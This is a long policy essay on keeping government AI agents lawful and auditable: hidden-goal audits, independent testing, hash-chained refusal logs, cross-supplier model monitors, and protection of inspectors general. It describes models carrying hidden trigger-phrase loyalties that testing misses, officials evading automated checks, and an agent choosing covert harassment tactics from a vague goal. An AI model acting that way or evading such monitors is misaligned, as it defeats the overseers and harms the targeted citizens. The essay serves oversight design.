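Testers may fail to notice that a model has a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, failed. Many government buyers would have no more access than the fourth team.

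Running more tests doesn't reliably reveal a loyalty that depends on a secret phrase. If an agent refused all of 3,000 illegal test orders, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence that it would obey fewer than about one in 1,000 similar orders. But that estimate doesn't apply to an order that contains the phrase, because none of the test orders did.

The Pentagon raised a version of the same problem with Anthropic when Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a model controlled by a "hostile party". Lin found nothing to support this in Anthropic's case, but a buyer can't rule out such flaws just by trusting the seller. Citizens likewise can't take the government's word that its model has no loyalty to the president. Both need someone independent to examine the model and how it was trained.

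### Conditions on what the government may buy and run

Procurement law, which governs how agencies buy things, is probably the best place to put these limits. Hegseth used it in January 2026, when he ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Congress could override that order with conditions that apply to every agency, and extend them to models that agencies build or download for themselves. For agents that can search personal data, open investigations or act against individuals, a statute could require the following:

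- The agent must pass an independent test of law-following before use, and again after anyone retrains it or changes its standing instructions.
- The testers must have access to the model's internals and training records.
- The agency must run exactly the version that passed, which it can prove by comparing a digital fingerprint of the files.
- The system must record every refusal and the order that prompted it, and an official may not simply send the order to another model.
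- The government may decline to buy from a company that insists on extra limits, but may not penalize its other business.

The independent testers would need protection from the president, as any auditor of the executive does. The testers should keep some of the test orders secret so that developers can't train models to recognize them.

Using several suppliers would help if their models had to agree. The agency could have one company's agent do the work and models from two other companies review the whole chain of tasks, including the purpose the official gave for each task. If each of the three models independently had a 50 percent chance of spotting an illegal order split into separate tasks, at least one would catch it 87.5 percent of the time. Models trained on similar data will tend to miss the same things, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a hidden loyalty planted in one company's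 model would have much less effect if two others could block it.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest building enforcement into the hardware. AI chips could be designed to run only agents with a certificate showing they had passed the test, and Congress could require agencies to use only those chips. That would make it much harder for an agency to swap in a retrained model quietly, but whoever issued the certificates would gain a great deal of power. Requiring two separate bodies to sign each certificate would reduce that risk.

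O'Keefe and colleagues consider delay the most significant objection to their proposal. Testing could keep useful AI out of government while other countries adopt it quickly. But the test could cover only AI agents with power over individuals, which would exempt most of the agents government uses. An agent that schedules meetings or explains a benefits form can do limited damage.

People could also die if the agent wrongly refused an order in an emergency. The law could let a senior official override the agent for a limited time if the official signed a written reason and a court received it automatically. Presidents might abuse this override, but doing so would leave evidence, and the court could stop the work. The law would also have to name the officials who may sign, to prevent a repeat of 2004.

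Finally, a president might order an agency to ignore the procurement law altogether. Congress could discourage this by attaching the law's conditions to the agency's funding, since officials who knowingly spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated commit a crime. The threat works only if someone is willing to prosecute, perhaps under a later administration. It would most deter the technicians and contractors who have to install an untested model and can't count on a pardon.

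## Auditing by people the president cannot easily dismiss

An AI agent's record of the orders it refused is useful only if somebody outside the chain of command reads it. Congress has given similar work to inspectors general, who audit an agency from the inside, and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines counterterrorism programs from the outside. Both can read secret files. Auditors can still miss what an agency has hidden or lose their jobs for finding it, and AI makes it more likely that they will miss something.

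### What inspectors general and the Board can do

An inspector general's main power is access to information. The Inspector General Act entitles the office to nearly all of the agency's records and lets it subpoena documents from outside the government, which matters for AI because a contractor may hold the training data. Inspectors general report to the agency head and, at least twice a year, to Congress. If one reports an especially serious problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general also report suspected crimes to the attorney general.

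However, an inspector general can't halt a program, discipline an official or delete a file. Congress intended this, because auditors who ran part of a program would be auditing their own work. In several departments, including Defense and Justice, the department head can even stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, but has to notify Congress.

The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them for staggered six-year terms, according to Midpage's summary, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). No more than three may belong to the same party. Members can read any agency's classified records on counterterrorism, but must ask the attorney general to subpoena a private company. They report to the president and Congress, and their recommendations are not binding.

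The Board's remit is narrower than its name suggests. Judge Reggie Walton's *Memorandum Opinion* in a 2025 lawsuit over the Board describes its task as analyzing the government's counterterrorism actions and policies. A program to monitor protesters in the name of public order, or one aimed at foreign spies, might fall outside that remit.

### An audit that changed the FBI and two that changed nothing

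In 2006 Congress told the Justice Department's inspector general to examine the FBI's national security letters, which demand business records without a court order. The auditors read 77 case files and in 17 of them found possible violations that the FBI had not reported. They also found that FBI staff had obtained phone records with more than 700 "exigent letters", many of which promised the phone company a subpoena that nobody had requested. After the findings came out in March 2007, the FBI banned exigent letters and set up an office to check its own compliance with the law.

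The CIA's inspector general reviewed the agency's mail-opening program around 1960 and recommended preparing a cover story in case it leaked. A second review in 1969 found that the letters yielded little useful intelligence, but CIA officers kept opening them for four more years. At that time the inspector general answered only to the CIA's director, so the findings never reached anyone with a reason to act on them.

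The FBI audit had two advantages besides a better-protected auditor. Congress had ordered it and was waiting for the results, and the auditors read the original files. When GAO, Congress's auditor, studied FBI domestic intelligence in the 1970s, it had to rely largely on summaries that FBI staff wrote for it.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes two obstacles to auditing AI in a secret program. The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is national security secrecy. Deeks argues that together they weaken every existing check on secret programs, including inspectors general.

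Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security program, gives some of Deeks's examples in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025), her review of the book. According to the review, government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they won't know which incidents to investigate.

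Deeks wants the executive branch to report high-risk uses of AI to Congress, much as it already reports covert action. Patel supports more reporting but thinks this would be harder for AI. Officials can report a covert operation as a single event, but an AI system may run all day and make thousands of small decisions. Congress would have to decide which of those decisions it wanted to hear about, and its staff might not understand the reports.

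The inner box is probably the smaller obstacle to detecting political abuse. Nobody could see inside J. Edgar Hoover's head, but investigators still worked out what he had done from orders, memos and files. An AI agent leaves similar evidence if somebody designs it to. Auditors can also run the agent again with one fact changed, which they can't do with a person. Suppose they give it the same case 200 times with a protester who opposes the president and 200 times with one who supports the president. If it recommends an investigation 60 times for the opponent and 20 times for the supporter, they have strong evidence of bias without knowing how the model works. But they need access to the model and the original case, so they still have to get through the outer box.

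### What the log must contain

| What to record | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|
| The order, word for word, with the agent's standing instructions | A harmless order can lead to an illegal search if the standing instructions send the agent to the wrong data |
| The person who gave the order, and any agents that passed it on | Otherwise the log may show only that one program instructed another |
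| Every record the agent read, including those it didn't use | Reading someone's messages can break the law even if nothing comes of it |
| The exact model version | Auditors need the same model to repeat the decision |
| What the agent did, and who received the result | This connects the search to whatever happened to the person afterwards |
| Every refusal, and what the official ordered next | An official may reword an illegal order until an agent accepts it |

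The log could become a dangerous file on Americans, so it should point to the records an agent read without copying them. Auditors' searches of the log should be logged too.

An agency that holds the only copy of an AI agent's log can edit it. The inspector general should receive each entry as the agent creates it, and someone outside the executive branch should be able to prove that nobody changed it later. A hash can provide that proof. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry changes every hash after it. The agency could send GAO the latest hash every hour. GAO would learn nothing about the agency's work, but auditors could check years later that the log up to that hour had not been changed since.

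The hashes can't show that the log is complete. The NSA kept its watch-list reports out of the regular files and gave them no serial numbers, and an agency could also run an agent with its logging switched off. Each database should keep its own record of who or what has read it, so that auditors can look for reads that don't appear in the agents' log. The 2007 auditors made a similar check by hand when they compared the FBI's central database with the case files and found about 17 percent more letters in the files.

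### Sampling a million actions

Suppose an agency's AI agents take a million actions a day, and 100 of them illegally target the president's opponents. If auditors check 1,000 actions at random, they have less than a 10 percent chance of finding even one illegal action. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to check about 30,000.

Auditors can do much better by looking where political abuse is likely. Suppose 2,000 of the day's actions concern members of Congress, candidates, judges or journalists, and all 100 illegal ones are among them. A random check of 60 of those 2,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one illegal action. Auditors should also sample heavily from orders that came from political appointees and orders that followed a refusal. They would still need some purely random checks, because a local protest organizer wouldn't appear on any list of prominent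 people.

A second AI model could read the whole log. If each entry ran to 1,000 tokens, a day's log would cost about $1,000 to process at $1 per million tokens. But if the model wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of entries, auditors would have 1,000 false alarms to clear every day. An office of 20 or 30 people could manage that if they had software to group similar cases.

The auditors, not the agency, should choose and run this model, and it should come from a different supplier than the agents it checks. They should also test it by planting invented violations in a copy of the log. A model that found 45 of 50 planted violations would still miss one in ten, and probably a larger share of those that a careful official had tried to disguise.

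### How a later government could learn the checks

A check that works well today may help a dishonest government later. Andrew Peterson, a political scientist at the University of Poitiers, argues this with a mathematical model in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026). The model divides government actions into the clearly legal, the clearly illegal and a contested group in between. An automated compliance check has to pass or flag each contested action. To be defensible, it must also treat similar cases alike, which makes its judgments predictable.

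In the model, one government builds the check and a successor inherits it. A successor who wants to abuse power can do it openly and risk detection, or study the check and find abusive actions that pass. Peterson's example is a leader who turns a regulator against political opponents. The leader's staff could revise the paperwork until an AI review system passed it, then reuse that version in thousands of cases, without having to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively.

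Once blatant violations have become too risky, reforms that make the process more standardized and easier to audit can increase the danger, because they show insiders more clearly what will pass. This result is theoretical and depends on how freely a successor can experiment. But the FBI's searches of Americans' messages make it plausible, since agents could avoid the 2024 ban on searches for evidence of crime by stating a foreign intelligence purpose.

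Peterson doesn't conclude that governments should abandon standard checks. An auditor could make them harder to learn by keeping some secret, changing them regularly and treating a long series of rejected drafts as a warning sign. Auditors should examine results as well as paperwork. Suppose the tax authority normally audits 40 of every 10,000 people with a certain type of return. If it audits 120 of every 10,000 who also donated to the opposition, the difference needs explaining even if all 120 files contain perfect justifications.

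### The dismissals of January 2025

These methods depend on the auditor keeping the job. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two of the cabinet departments. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The law allows a president to dismiss an inspector general, but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons, neither of which Trump gave. In 1981, Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited, but he rehired some after members of Congress objected.

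Eight of the inspectors general dismissed in 2025 sued, including the one for the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. The White House had called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had broken the law, and wrote "That much is obvious", CBS News reported. But she refused to reinstate them because Trump could give the proper notice and dismiss them again, according to The Washington Times (2025). Government Executive (2025) reported that she considered the missing notice a violation of the statute, but not extraordinary enough to justify an injunction. She put off deciding on back pay.

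The notice requirement was meant to give Congress time to react. It failed, like the deadline for publishing FISA Court opinions, because nothing happened when the president ignored it.

The Board's case turned out worse for independent oversight. Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* recounts that Trump had also dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Board then lacked the quorum it needs for official decisions.

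Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The statute doesn't say that a president needs a reason to dismiss a member, but they argued in their *Complaint* (2025) that its other provisions implied this requirement, because members who feared dismissal couldn't give Congress candid advice. Judge Walton agreed in May 2025, writing that the president's position would make the Board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

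Six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling during the appeal (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one (*Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The dispute was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, since James was then urging the court to protect the Board's independence from the president (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

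### *Trump v. Slaughter* and what it leaves open

The similar case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute let a president dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed her because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who exercises it does so on the president's behalf and the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court considered the work of the Federal Trade Commission plainly executive, because the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's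 Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such commissions. Roberts argued that this makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame.

Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called some of the ruling's language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported that, the day after the ruling, the Court declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the board that reviews federal workers' complaints about being fired. An auditor's staff might need that board's protection.

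But the opinion leaves a gap that matters for auditors. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. He cited an older decision that distinguished the power to sue people from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes another passage, under which Congress may create independent agencies to "assist it with its functions".

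The Board fits this description fairly well, since it investigates and advises but can't punish anyone or write binding rules. Its case is weaker because Congress placed it inside the executive branch and told it to advise the president as well. Inspectors general have a weaker claim than the Board because they work inside the agencies, some of their investigators can make arrests, and the statute already allows the president to dismiss them.

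The Court also left unsettled whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", lower-ranking officials who work under an agency head, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). These may include the inspectors general whom agency heads appoint. The administration has argued that immigration judges are inferior officers whom the attorney general can dismiss without restriction. The full Federal Circuit appeals court agreed to review that claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The appeals court was expected to consider it that fall, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026).

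After *Slaughter*, Congress can probably give an official either protection from dismissal by the president or the power to give orders, but not both. An auditor needs the protection more. The 2007 audit of the FBI worked even though the auditors could not give orders, because Congress and the public acted on its findings.

### Where to put the auditor

| Place | Who can dismiss the auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
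|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agency (inspector general) | The president or the agency head | Daily access to files and staff | Can lose the job overnight |
| Independent commission (the Board) | Probably the president, until a court rules otherwise | Members from both parties | Stops working if it loses its quorum |
| Congress (GAO) | Congress | Outside the president's control | Limited access to intelligence files |
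| The courts (technical staff of the FISA Court) | The judges | The judges can refuse to approve a program | Sees only what needs the court's approval |

GAO looks like the best place for the outside copy of the log's hashes and for a permanent team of AI auditors. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can cut that term short. But the president nominates a successor when the term ends, and Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.

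Congress would have to give GAO better access. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could designate almost anything this way, and the FBI once called COINTELPRO counterintelligence. By law, this exception should not apply to any system that searches Americans' data.

GAO also depends on Congress wanting audits. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, although the cut didn't become law. If the president's party controls both chambers, the party's leaders may prefer not to know what the agencies are doing. Setting the auditors' budget as a share of what the agencies spend on AI would help, because Congress would then have to pass a new law to cut their funding. Patel suggests a similar link for agencies' own privacy offices.

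Relying on GAO alone would therefore be risky. Inspectors general should keep doing the daily auditing, since they know the agency and its staff trust them more than they trust outsiders. The FISA Court's technical adviser should have the logs of any system the court has approved. A president who wanted to block all three would have to dismiss the inspector general, win over Congress and defy a court, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

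The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way Congress could limit presidents after *Slaughter*. If a regulator can't act without enough members, the Senate can restrain it by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. For a watchdog, the same rule works against Congress, because a president can stop the watchdog from acting by dismissing its members. *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a related problem at the federal election commission that sets standards for voting machines. After Trump removed the commission's leaders in July 2026, its career staff could continue routine work, but larger decisions could stall.

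If an oversight board loses its quorum, its senior career official should be able to open and publish audits until new members arrive. If the president dismissed that official too, the agencies' authority to run the AI systems under audit should end after 60 days unless the Government Accountability Office took over the audits. The president would then gain little by emptying the board. The president could also end the deadlock at any time by letting the audit continue, which responds to opponents who might say the rule lets auditors use national security as leverage.

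Supporters of the unitary executive theory would also object that unelected auditors could use leaks and slanted reports to undermine an elected president. Some auditors surely have political views. But these auditors couldn't stop a policy, and their reports would go to elected people who could ignore them. Auditors would also help the president find out when agencies act without the president's knowledge, which the theory's supporters rightly worry about. For example, an auditor with full access might have told Nixon that the CIA was still opening mail.

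### What the frontier AI bills would do

Three proposals in Congress in late 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most capable AI models, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by December 4.

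The Commerce Department is a reasonable place for a regulator of companies but a poor one for a check on the president, who can dismiss the secretary of commerce at any time. *Slaughter* suggests that Congress couldn't protect the regulator's head from dismissal either, because blocking a company's product is an exercise of executive power. A president could even use the regulator against a company whose models refused illegal orders, by having it declare the models unsafe. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry plausible.

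Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to publish its test results and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. It should also have someone other than the regulator test the government's own AI agents. A regulator under the president can tell the public whether a model might help terrorists build a weapon, but people would have little reason to believe it if it said the model wouldn't help the president spy on them.

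### Auditors who stay in the building

An audit that begins after a complaint may be too late for an AI agent that can finish its work in an afternoon. The leading AI companies began trying more continuous auditing in 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

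GAO could place a similar team inside each agency that uses AI agents on Americans' data. Its members would have security clearances, desks in the building and their own access to the log. If they found a strange entry, they could ask an engineer about it the same day. The agency could remove secrets from the team's public reports, and members of Congress with the right clearance would get the full versions.

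The companies agreed to their arrangements and can presumably end them. An agency with something to hide wouldn't volunteer to be audited, so a statute would have to guarantee the team's access. The law should specify exactly what the auditors may see, and cut off the agents' access to the data if the agency locks the auditors out.

Auditors who spend years inside an agency may also start to adopt its views. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its bank examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. GAO could move its staff to a different agency every two or three years and have a separate team repeat some of their checks. Rotation would reduce expertise somewhat, since a newcomer may need months to understand a complicated surveillance system. GAO should therefore stagger the moves so that every team keeps some experienced people.

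## Getting evidence of abuse to Congress, the courts and the public

An auditor who finds an abuse still has to get the evidence to someone who will act on it. Official overseers have a poor record of telling the public about secret surveillance. Americans learned about five of the best-known programs from a former Army captain, a group of burglars, newspaper reporters and an NSA contractor. In four of the five cases, a judge or some members of Congress already knew at least part of the story.

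| Program and date of exposure | Who exposed it | What overseers already knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army spying on civilians, January 1970 | Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain | Apparently nothing | Senate hearings, and new limits on the Army |
| FBI disruption of political groups, March 1971 | Burglars who broke into an FBI office | A House subcommittee had heard about parts of it since 1958 | The FBI ended COINTELPRO seven weeks later |
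| CIA domestic operations, December 1974 | Seymour Hersh of the New York Times | Two members of Congress had discussed the CIA's own list of them | The Church Committee |
| Warrantless NSA surveillance, December 2005 | James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times | A few congressional leaders and the FISA Court's presiding judge knew of it | Congress authorized much of it in 2008 |
| Bulk collection of phone records, June 2013 | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor | The FISA Court and the intelligence committees knew of it | Congress ended it in 2015 |

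### How the Army's denials fell apart

Pyle had taught at the Army's intelligence school. His article relied largely on a few conversations and a short tour of the Maryland base where the Army kept its computer files, according to *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (1974) by Lawrence Baskir, chief counsel of the Senate subcommittee that investigated. Common Dreams (2020) reported that the New York Times turned the article down, but that after the Washington Monthly published it, 41 other newspapers carried it. Democracy Now! reported that the article prompted fifty congressional inquiries within a month.

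When legislators inquired, the Army's general counsel sent them a long, reassuring reply, and most of them dropped the matter. Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the subcommittee, continued because the letter gave no details on any of his sixteen specific questions. His staff could see what was missing because Pyle was advising them. The general counsel may have been sincere. He passed on to Congress the Army's assurance that certain computers did not exist, then came across them on a field inspection.

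By the fall of 1970 the investigation was losing momentum. Then an NBC documentary prompted John O'Brien, a former Army intelligence sergeant, to write to several people who appeared in it. He said his unit had watched elected officials, including Senator Adlai Stevenson III. The secretary of the Army denied this after a three-day check in which the Army questioned only two of O'Brien's former superiors. Two months later the Army admitted it had a file on Stevenson. Meanwhile, someone in uniform at the Pentagon was secretly keeping Ervin's staff informed.

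Even a determined Senate investigation depended on former insiders, one current insider and reporters who kept working on the story. Baskir explains that few investigations get that far because agencies deny and delay without openly refusing. They know that legislators seldom have time for a long inquiry that may find nothing.

### What overseers knew but did not tell

William Davidon, who organized the burglary of the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, believed there was no other way to prove that the Bureau was spying on antiwar activists, according to Eddington. The burglars took more than 1,000 documents and mailed copies to newspapers. One memo recommended more interviews with activists to increase their "paranoia" and make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox", The New York Review of Books reported at the time. The NBC reporter Carl Stern then spent 18 months in court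 to get the memos on COINTELPRO, according to the House Judiciary Committee.

J. Edgar Hoover had described parts of COINTELPRO to a House appropriations subcommittee years earlier. The Church Committee found that in 1958 he told the subcommittee about an "intensive program" to disrupt the Communist Party. He later described how the FBI got the party's hall rentals canceled at the last minute and filled its meetings with opponents. An FBI official who attended several of these briefings said the members made "no critical comment". Hoover apparently told them more than he told the Justice Department or the White House.

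The CIA's overseers also had a chance to act before the press did. In May 1973 the agency's director ordered staff to report anything that might violate its charter, and they produced nearly 700 pages, later nicknamed the "Family Jewels". William Colby, the incoming director, went through the material with Representative Lucien Nedzi and Senator Stuart Symington. In an oral history published by the CIA, Colby recalled that Nedzi had suggested releasing it to get the catharsis over with, but that he had talked Nedzi out of it. Symington didn't seem eager to know. Nobody told the White House, so Hersh's report surprised President Ford, according to the National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe*.

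Colby also thought that Hersh could not have written the story without the 1973 review. An internal investigation can therefore be useful even if the officials who receive it do nothing, because it collects the evidence in one place.

These five cases make outsiders look more important than they are, since a program that an official quietly ends rarely becomes a scandal. In 1973, a new IRS commissioner abolished a political intelligence unit soon after taking office. A decade earlier, the CIA had stopped secretly giving drugs to unsuspecting people after its inspector general objected. But the Church Committee found that such cases were less frequent, and that "public airing" had been the most effective way to end or reform abuses. Official investigators have been better at establishing the extent of an abuse once someone else had drawn attention to it than at discovering it themselves.

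### What the intelligence committees can demand

Until the mid-1970s, the members of Congress who oversaw the CIA mostly trusted it. In 1974 Congress barred spending on covert action unless the president reported to Congress that it was important to national security. A 1980 law, passed after Congress created the two intelligence committees, went further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", tell them about significant plans in advance and report illegal activities. Agencies must do this even when members don't know what to ask.

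The same law made an exception for the most sensitive covert actions. In "extraordinary circumstances", a president may limit advance notice to the "Gang of Eight" (the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee). The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for this limit. After 180 days, the president must also either inform all members of the committees or explain why the limit is still needed.

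The eight cannot veto an operation. According to critics, they also can't take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to other committee members about what they hear. Supporters answer that the eight can object to the president in person and use Congress's control of spending.

The NSA's warrantless surveillance program shows how little a restricted briefing may achieve. The Bush administration at first told only the four senior intelligence committee members, an arrangement with no basis in statute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. The Federation also reported that Dennis Blair, later the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the program wasn't a covert action, so even the eight-person rule for covert actions should not have applied. In 2003 one of the four, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President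 Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the program without help from staff or lawyers. He wrote the letter by hand because he couldn't show it to a typist, and he kept a copy in a safe.

Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, said leading members of Congress had been kept well informed, according to HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*. That may be true, but Rockefeller could do very little with the information. Most other members still had not received a detailed briefing when they debated expanding FISA (Spaulding, 2008). Congress then ordered five inspectors general to review the program. They interviewed more than 200 people, but John Ashcroft, John Yoo and two other senior figures refused to speak to them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report*.

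Even fully briefed members of Congress may be unable to tell the public what they know. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the NSA's phone records program but could not contradict him without revealing classified information. Since 1976 a Senate rule has let the intelligence committee ask the full Senate to publish classified information over a president's objection, but the Senate has apparently never done so.

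The committees can still have considerable influence in private. A former deputy staff director of the Senate committee says in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* that covert actions are almost always dropped or greatly changed if the committees express strong reservations. Outsiders can't check this claim, but it is plausible, since a president wouldn't want to take the blame alone if an operation failed.

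The Senate committee also spent five years investigating the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects and published a damning summary in 2014. Before the investigation, the CIA had frustrated the committee for years with late, incomplete and misleading briefings, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight* (2015). *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (Langston, 2015) reports that the CIA admitted its staff had improperly accessed the computer network that the committee's staff were using during the investigation.

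### Why members of Congress have little reason to look

Members of Congress gain few votes from overseeing intelligence agencies. In an interview with Good Authority, Zegart recalled Hayden's remark that nobody gets a bridge built by serving on an intelligence committee. The subject also takes a long time to learn, and members can't tell voters much about what they have done. Her book *Eyes on Spies* found that Congress oversees intelligence much less than it oversees other areas.

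Congress also weakens its own intelligence committees. They can threaten to cut an agency's budget, but other committees write the spending bills. According to Mother Jones, both chambers have repeatedly rejected proposals to let the intelligence committees write those bills, which would take that power away from members of the other committees.

Party loyalty can also weaken oversight. Kriner (2009) studied congressional oversight of the Iraq war and concluded that the majority party's interests conflicted with Congress's weak institutional incentive to supervise the executive. A president may therefore face the least scrutiny when his party controls Congress and he has the most support for expanding his power. A safeguard that sends evidence only to committee chairs would fail in those years, because the chairs would belong to the president's party.

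### Why victims rarely win in court

People who suspect the government is watching them usually can't prove it, and federal courts hear only people who can show that they have been injured or soon will be. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists sued over the Army program that Pyle had exposed. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that fear of being watched was not enough to let them sue. Justice William Rehnquist cast a deciding vote, although as a Justice Department lawyer he had testified about the program to Ervin's subcommittee.

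The Court used similar reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, but the majority said the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government would intercept their calls. The government had assured the justices that it would notify criminal defendants if it used evidence from Section 702 surveillance against them, so someone would eventually be able to challenge the surveillance in court. But prosecutors were not giving that notice, and started only later that year. The Brennan Center for Justice describes a related practice, "parallel construction", in which investigators hide how they first obtained information, so a defendant may never learn about the surveillance.

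By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was able to challenge the phone records program because Snowden had leaked a court order addressed to Verizon, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer.

Plaintiffs who clear this hurdle may still lose because the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. The Supreme Court recognized this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The Air Force refused to give the widows the accident report, saying it would reveal secret equipment, and the Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

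The government once accidentally gave an Islamic charity a classified document that indicated the NSA had intercepted the charity's communications with its lawyers. The charity couldn't use the document in court, but a judge found from public evidence that the surveillance was illegal and awarded two of the lawyers about $20,000 each. In 2012 an appeals court reversed the awards because Congress had not clearly allowed such claims against the government.

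### What AI changes

The people who exposed the older programs often had junior jobs. O'Brien was a sergeant. Another of Ervin's witnesses, who had been a clerk-typist on the Army task force that responded to Pyle, testified that the task force had tried to mislead the Army's civilian leaders. If agencies give such jobs to AI agents built to keep secrets, they may never hire the person who would have exposed the next abuse.

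The people who remained would mostly be engineers and administrators. Snowden had that kind of job, and he could copy far more than the Media burglars could carry. AI could therefore reduce the number of potential leakers while giving each one better evidence. Leakers would also have a harder time convincing people that the evidence was real, since officials could say AI had generated it. An inspector general with a copy of an agency's logs could use the hashes held by Congress's auditor to check whether a leaked entry was genuine.

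AI could also make it harder to trace an act to an official. Investigators were able to trace the FBI's anonymous letters through its files because FBI agents had asked headquarters for permission to send them. An official could give an AI agent a vague goal, such as reducing support for a protest, and the AI agent might decide on its own to write such letters. The official could then truthfully say that nobody had ordered them. Whoever sets an AI agent's goal should therefore also have to answer for what it does.

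### Automatic reports to Congress

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send real-time updates to congressional committees or comply with subpoenas automatically. The simplest version would use fixed triggers, so that neither the agency nor the AI agent decided what Congress should hear. A report could go out whenever:

- an agent searches private data for a member of Congress, a candidate, a judge or a journalist;
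- an official overrides an agent's refusal;
- somebody turns off an agent's logging or changes the instructions that limit what it may do.

The senior member from each party on both committees should receive the report at the same time, and any of the four should be able to demand the full record. This would give the president's opponents access even when they are in the minority. The report would identify the order and the official behind it but leave out private messages, which the members don't need in order to ask questions.

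Some of these searches would be legitimate. If the FBI suspected a member of Congress of working for a foreign government, an automatic report might reach the suspect's friends. A judge should therefore be able to delay a report for a limited time, and court staff should keep count of the delays. The president might also claim a constitutional right to control secrets, but agencies already have to report illegal activity to the committees. Automatic reports would mainly take away their discretion over whether to admit it.

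### AI agents that report wrongdoing themselves

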